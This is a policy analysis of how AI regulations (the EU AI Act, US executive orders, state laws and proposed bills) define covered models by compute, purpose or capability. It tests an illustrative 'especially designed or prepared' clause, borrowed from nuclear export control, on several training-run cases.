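Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models "specifically developed and put into service" for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. This combines a design test with an end-use test, because both the reason for making the model and its actual use must be scientific. A university could train a very capable language model for research and still be exempt. The exemption makes sense if the model stays in the laboratory, but it would be just as capable if someone stole it.

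A separate exception covers models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But the Commission counts even an unreleased model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for other people. A company that used an unreleased model to write the code for its products might meet that condition. A company that used the model only to design its next model would have a better argument for exemption, although some people worry most about that use.

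The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and these depend on the provider's "intended purpose". According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), regulators find that purpose in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Draft guidance from May 2026 treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude them. Under the American chip entry, a seller can gain by leaving servers out of a data sheet, but under this guidance an omission counts against the provider. That removes the incentive to be vague, though a provider can still exclude a use in writing and expect customers to ignore the exclusion. The duties for most high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

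### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but kept this timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for AI models through its AI Office. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists powers to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, among others. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model recalled from the market. Training does not require a license, so a company that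 notifies the Commission of a large run may start without waiting for approval.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the safety and security of models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission wanted the summaries mainly for copyright reasons, but they are also evidence of how general a model is, because a developer that trained a model on many unrelated subjects will find it hard to claim that it was built for one narrow task.

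If documents don't settle a dispute, the Commission can evaluate the model. This could be as simple as giving a supposedly narrow model unrelated tasks. Inspectors had no equivalent test for Iraq's aluminum tubes. But the guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### American rules that count operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

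The lower threshold reflected a concern that a fairly small biological model might help someone design a pathogen. It did not depend on the developer's aims, and an inspector with access to the data could check whether it applied. But a large language model could exceed the biological threshold with its training on biological data alone and still fall outside the order. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, 2 percent of them on biological sequences, would use 2 × 10²³ operations on biology, twice the biological limit. Its data would not be primarily biological, however, and its total would be well under 10²⁶.

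California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also contains a design test. A frontier model must be a foundation model, which California defines as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This test has had little practical effect so far, because hardly anyone uses 10²⁶ operations to train a narrow model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on compute and the size of the developer.

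These state laws require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They do not require permission to train a model.

### Proposals to license or stop runs

Several proposals would go further. The table compares the tests they use.

| Proposal | What it would do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Create a government testing program for advanced systems | Compute above 10²⁶, unless a new rule replaces it |
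| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026), temporary pause | Stop the training, modification and fine-tuning of advanced systems until a new department has rules in place | Compute of at least 10²⁵, adjusted every year |
| The same act, permanent ban | Forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence | Capability |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Let the government block releases and limit how fast developers advance | Safety standards, capability growth and development inputs |

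The 2025 bill has the simplest definition. It defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official in charge may propose another definition later.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill defines what its temporary measures cover by compute and what its permanent one covers by capability. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause on AI development would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. After that, companies would need government authorization to develop advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Both versions of the bill are still in committee.

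Its sponsors argue that the industry has not kept its own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points to statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honor those statements. A pause limited to dangerous projects would fit this argument poorly, because someone would first have to decide which projects were dangerous, and the department that would decide doesn't exist yet. A threshold based on the number of operations can apply from the first day, but read literally, the definition would also stop a climate model that needed 10²⁵ operations.

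In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarize the permanent ban as covering systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A developer who only wanted a better research assistant would break the ban if the assistant turned out to be that capable. The developer's state of mind matters more for punishment, since the prison sentences of up to 20 years apply to people who breach certain provisions recklessly.

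The ban extends to systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's aluminum entry also covers unhardened metal, but a laboratory can harden a sample by a standard process and measure the result. An evaluator can try to improve a model, but if the attempt fails, a more skilled team might still succeed.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills and ranks the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would let a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, make companies set and obey limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs to their development.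 The center could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These rules would depend on how a company develops a model rather than on the model's purpose. Most of them would take effect only after 18 months.

No such bill would easily become law. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

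The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses both compute and purpose to decide which training runs to restrict. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², but it provides for exceptions in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exceptions matter more than they would in a law that starts at 10²⁶, because the treaty's thresholds are low enough to affect ordinary scientific and industrial work.

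### An EDP clause for training runs

The invented clause below applies the nuclear export control phrase "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) to training runs. No law, bill or draft treaty contains it.

An illustrative clause could control "training runs of more than 10²³ operations that are especially designed or prepared to produce a general-purpose model". Under its notes, a general-purpose model would be one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of which of those tasks the developer wants it for. A run would be "prepared" if anyone had changed its data, code or starting parameters to suit it to producing such a model. Signs that a run is "especially designed" for this would include training data on many unrelated subjects, an output format that allows free text, and tests on unrelated tasks. Runs would count as one if they formed part of a single plan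 and a later run used the parameters that earlier runs produced.

The table tries the clause on four cases, assuming that a verifier has access to the developer's records and data center.

| Run | What a verifier could see | What only the developer knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Protein sequences as data, an output format limited to amino acids, tests on proteins | Whether it will later connect the model to a language model | Not covered |
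| Broad language model for a bank's help desk | Text from across the web, ordinary language-model code, the tests it chose to record | Whether the bank is the only intended customer | Covered |
| An outside firm's fine-tuning of a finished model | The starting parameters, the new data, the length of the run | What it will do with the result | Usually too small |
| One large run split into five | The chips, hours and starting parameters of each part | Whether it planned the parts together | Covered if the verifier can connect them |

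#### A protein model

Proteins are chains of 20 common types of amino acid, so a protein model may need only a few dozen output symbols. Such a model cannot write an essay, because it has no symbols for the words. A verifier can see this limit in the run's configuration before training begins, without having to trust the developer. The limit shows as much about the run's purpose as the three channels inside an enrichment centrifuge show about the machine's.

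The exemption would matter for models such as ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale trained in 2024. Training it took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the clause's threshold. But a narrow model may still be dangerous, and the 2023 order would have covered ESM3 because it was trained on biological data. A treaty that used the clause would need a separate entry for biology, probably based on data and compute.

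The evidence is also less clear when a developer trains a model on both protein sequences and scientific papers so that users can describe the protein they want in English. The output format may then include ordinary words, and the verifier has to judge how broad the model is from the mix of training data.

#### A broad model with one stated use

A model for a bank's help desk has to handle slang, misspellings and whatever customers mention about their lives. It is often cheapest to train it on a vast range of text, or to start from a model that somebody else trained that way. The developer can therefore truthfully say that it wanted a banking assistant, even though its training run looks like any other language-model run and produces a model that can also write software.

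Note 1 makes the eventual use irrelevant, which avoids a dispute over the developer's honesty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise covers equipment based on its technical function, such as enriching uranium, regardless of the buyer's reason for wanting it. For a training run, the equivalent function is producing a broadly capable model.

This makes the clause harder to evade, but it also means that purpose matters little, because a verifier who disregards the bank's needs is really predicting what the model will be able to do. The design test still gives a different result from a capability test when a model gains abilities its developer did not expect. Suppose a company trains a model only on computer code, to correct programming errors, and the comments in the code teach it to discuss many subjects in English. The company did not design the run to produce a general-purpose model, so the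 clause arguably does not cover it, although the EU's definition would.

#### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training run. Under Note 4, a developer's own fine-tuning counts as part of the original run if the developer planned the two together. If an outside firm downloads a finished model and trains it further for 10²¹ operations, that training is far below the threshold.

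The Commission makes a similar division in a different way. It treats further work by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the original training compute, or 2 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

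Both approaches can miss small changes that matter. A short training run can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In the ordinary sense, this "prepares" the model for misuse, but it does not produce a general-purpose model, because the model already was one. A verifier could compare the parameters before and after the run and examine the new data, if the firm kept it. But a few ordinary servers are enough for such a run, so in most cases no verifier would be present. The proposed American pause would cover any fine-tuning of advanced systems, however small the change. This would formally close the gap, but it would also stop a hospital from adapting such a model to its own records.

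#### A run in several parts

A developer who wants to use 4 × 10²³ operations could divide the work into five runs of 8 × 10²², each below the limit, just as a buyer can order graphite in small lots. If each run starts from the final parameters of the last, a verifier who sees all five can prove they are connected by matching those parameters. Data center records would show the chips and hours used for each run.

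The Commission's rules on total compute are a useful template here. If a developer merges several models or starts from existing parameters, the compute used to produce them counts toward the total. So does the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including examples the developer discards. But when a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger "parent" model, a process called distillation, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore have broad abilities and a small official total. It would still meet the EU's definition because of its generality, but the illustrative clause wouldn't cover it if its own training run used fewer than 10²³ operations.

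The hardest case involves separate specialist models. A company could train one for medicine, one for law and one for programming, and later add a small program that sends each question to the right specialist. Each run has a narrow purpose, but the whole system is general, much like a heavy water plant built from ordinary parts. Note 4 would not help unless the company combined the models' parameters. Even under a broader note, regulators would have to establish when the company planned the combined system, and it might have had the idea only after training all three models. If the specialists came from three companies in different countries, no single set of records would show a plan.

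### What a purpose test would spare, and what it would miss

The case for a purpose test is stronger at lower compute thresholds, where the test would spare more large, harmless runs. At 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations, a limit based only on compute would cover weather models, game-playing programs and scientific models that nobody suspects of becoming a general intelligence. Their developers would have to open their records to inspectors, wait for permission, or give up the work. At 10²⁶ operations, a purpose test would spare few runs, because the largest runs are overwhelmingly for language models and similar general systems.

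Regulators may have to lower a compute limit as training methods improve, because developers can then reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and more capable models gradually fall below the limit. They may also have reason to raise it, because the number of models above a fixed limit grows as companies spend more on chips. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, with tens of models expected to pass it within months. A description of purpose would not need adjusting for either trend.

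The main argument against a purpose test is that general ability is useful for almost every narrow purpose. Few people need weapon-strength centrifuge rotors for anything but centrifuges, whereas banks, hospitals and software companies have legitimate reasons to want a model that can do nearly everything. If stating such a purpose exempted a training run, most general-purpose runs would be exempt. If it didn't, as under Note 1, the test would depend on the model's expected abilities, and the word "purpose" would add little.

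Checking a run's purpose also requires more intrusive evidence than counting its operations. A verifier might estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. To learn what the run is for, the verifier needs the data, code and test results, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A rival government would be reluctant to show them, and could prepare innocent-looking substitutes for inspection. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would give the new department complete access to a company's digital and physical infrastructure. A national government might get such access by law, but under a treaty each side would have to grant it to the other.

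Mistakes are also harder to correct than in nuclear trade. German customs officers could seize Iraq's forgings in Frankfurt, and a tube needs a great deal more work before it can enrich uranium. But a trained model is a file, and revoking the run's exemption does not remove copies that have already been made.

These objections are weaker if purpose serves only as a ground for exemption and the developer bears the burden of proof. A run above a compute limit would be controlled unless the developer showed that the model will be unable to do general work. Showing that nobody wants it to do such work would not be enough. American law already puts a similar burden on exporters who rely on development records to show that a part is not specially designed. For a protein model or a chess program, the output format would be nearly enough proof, and the developer could reveal it without handing over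 its data. Proof would be harder for the developer of a speech transcriber, because the model produces ordinary text. That developer would have to show that the training data consisted of recordings and transcripts, and let someone test the finished model before anyone else received a copy.
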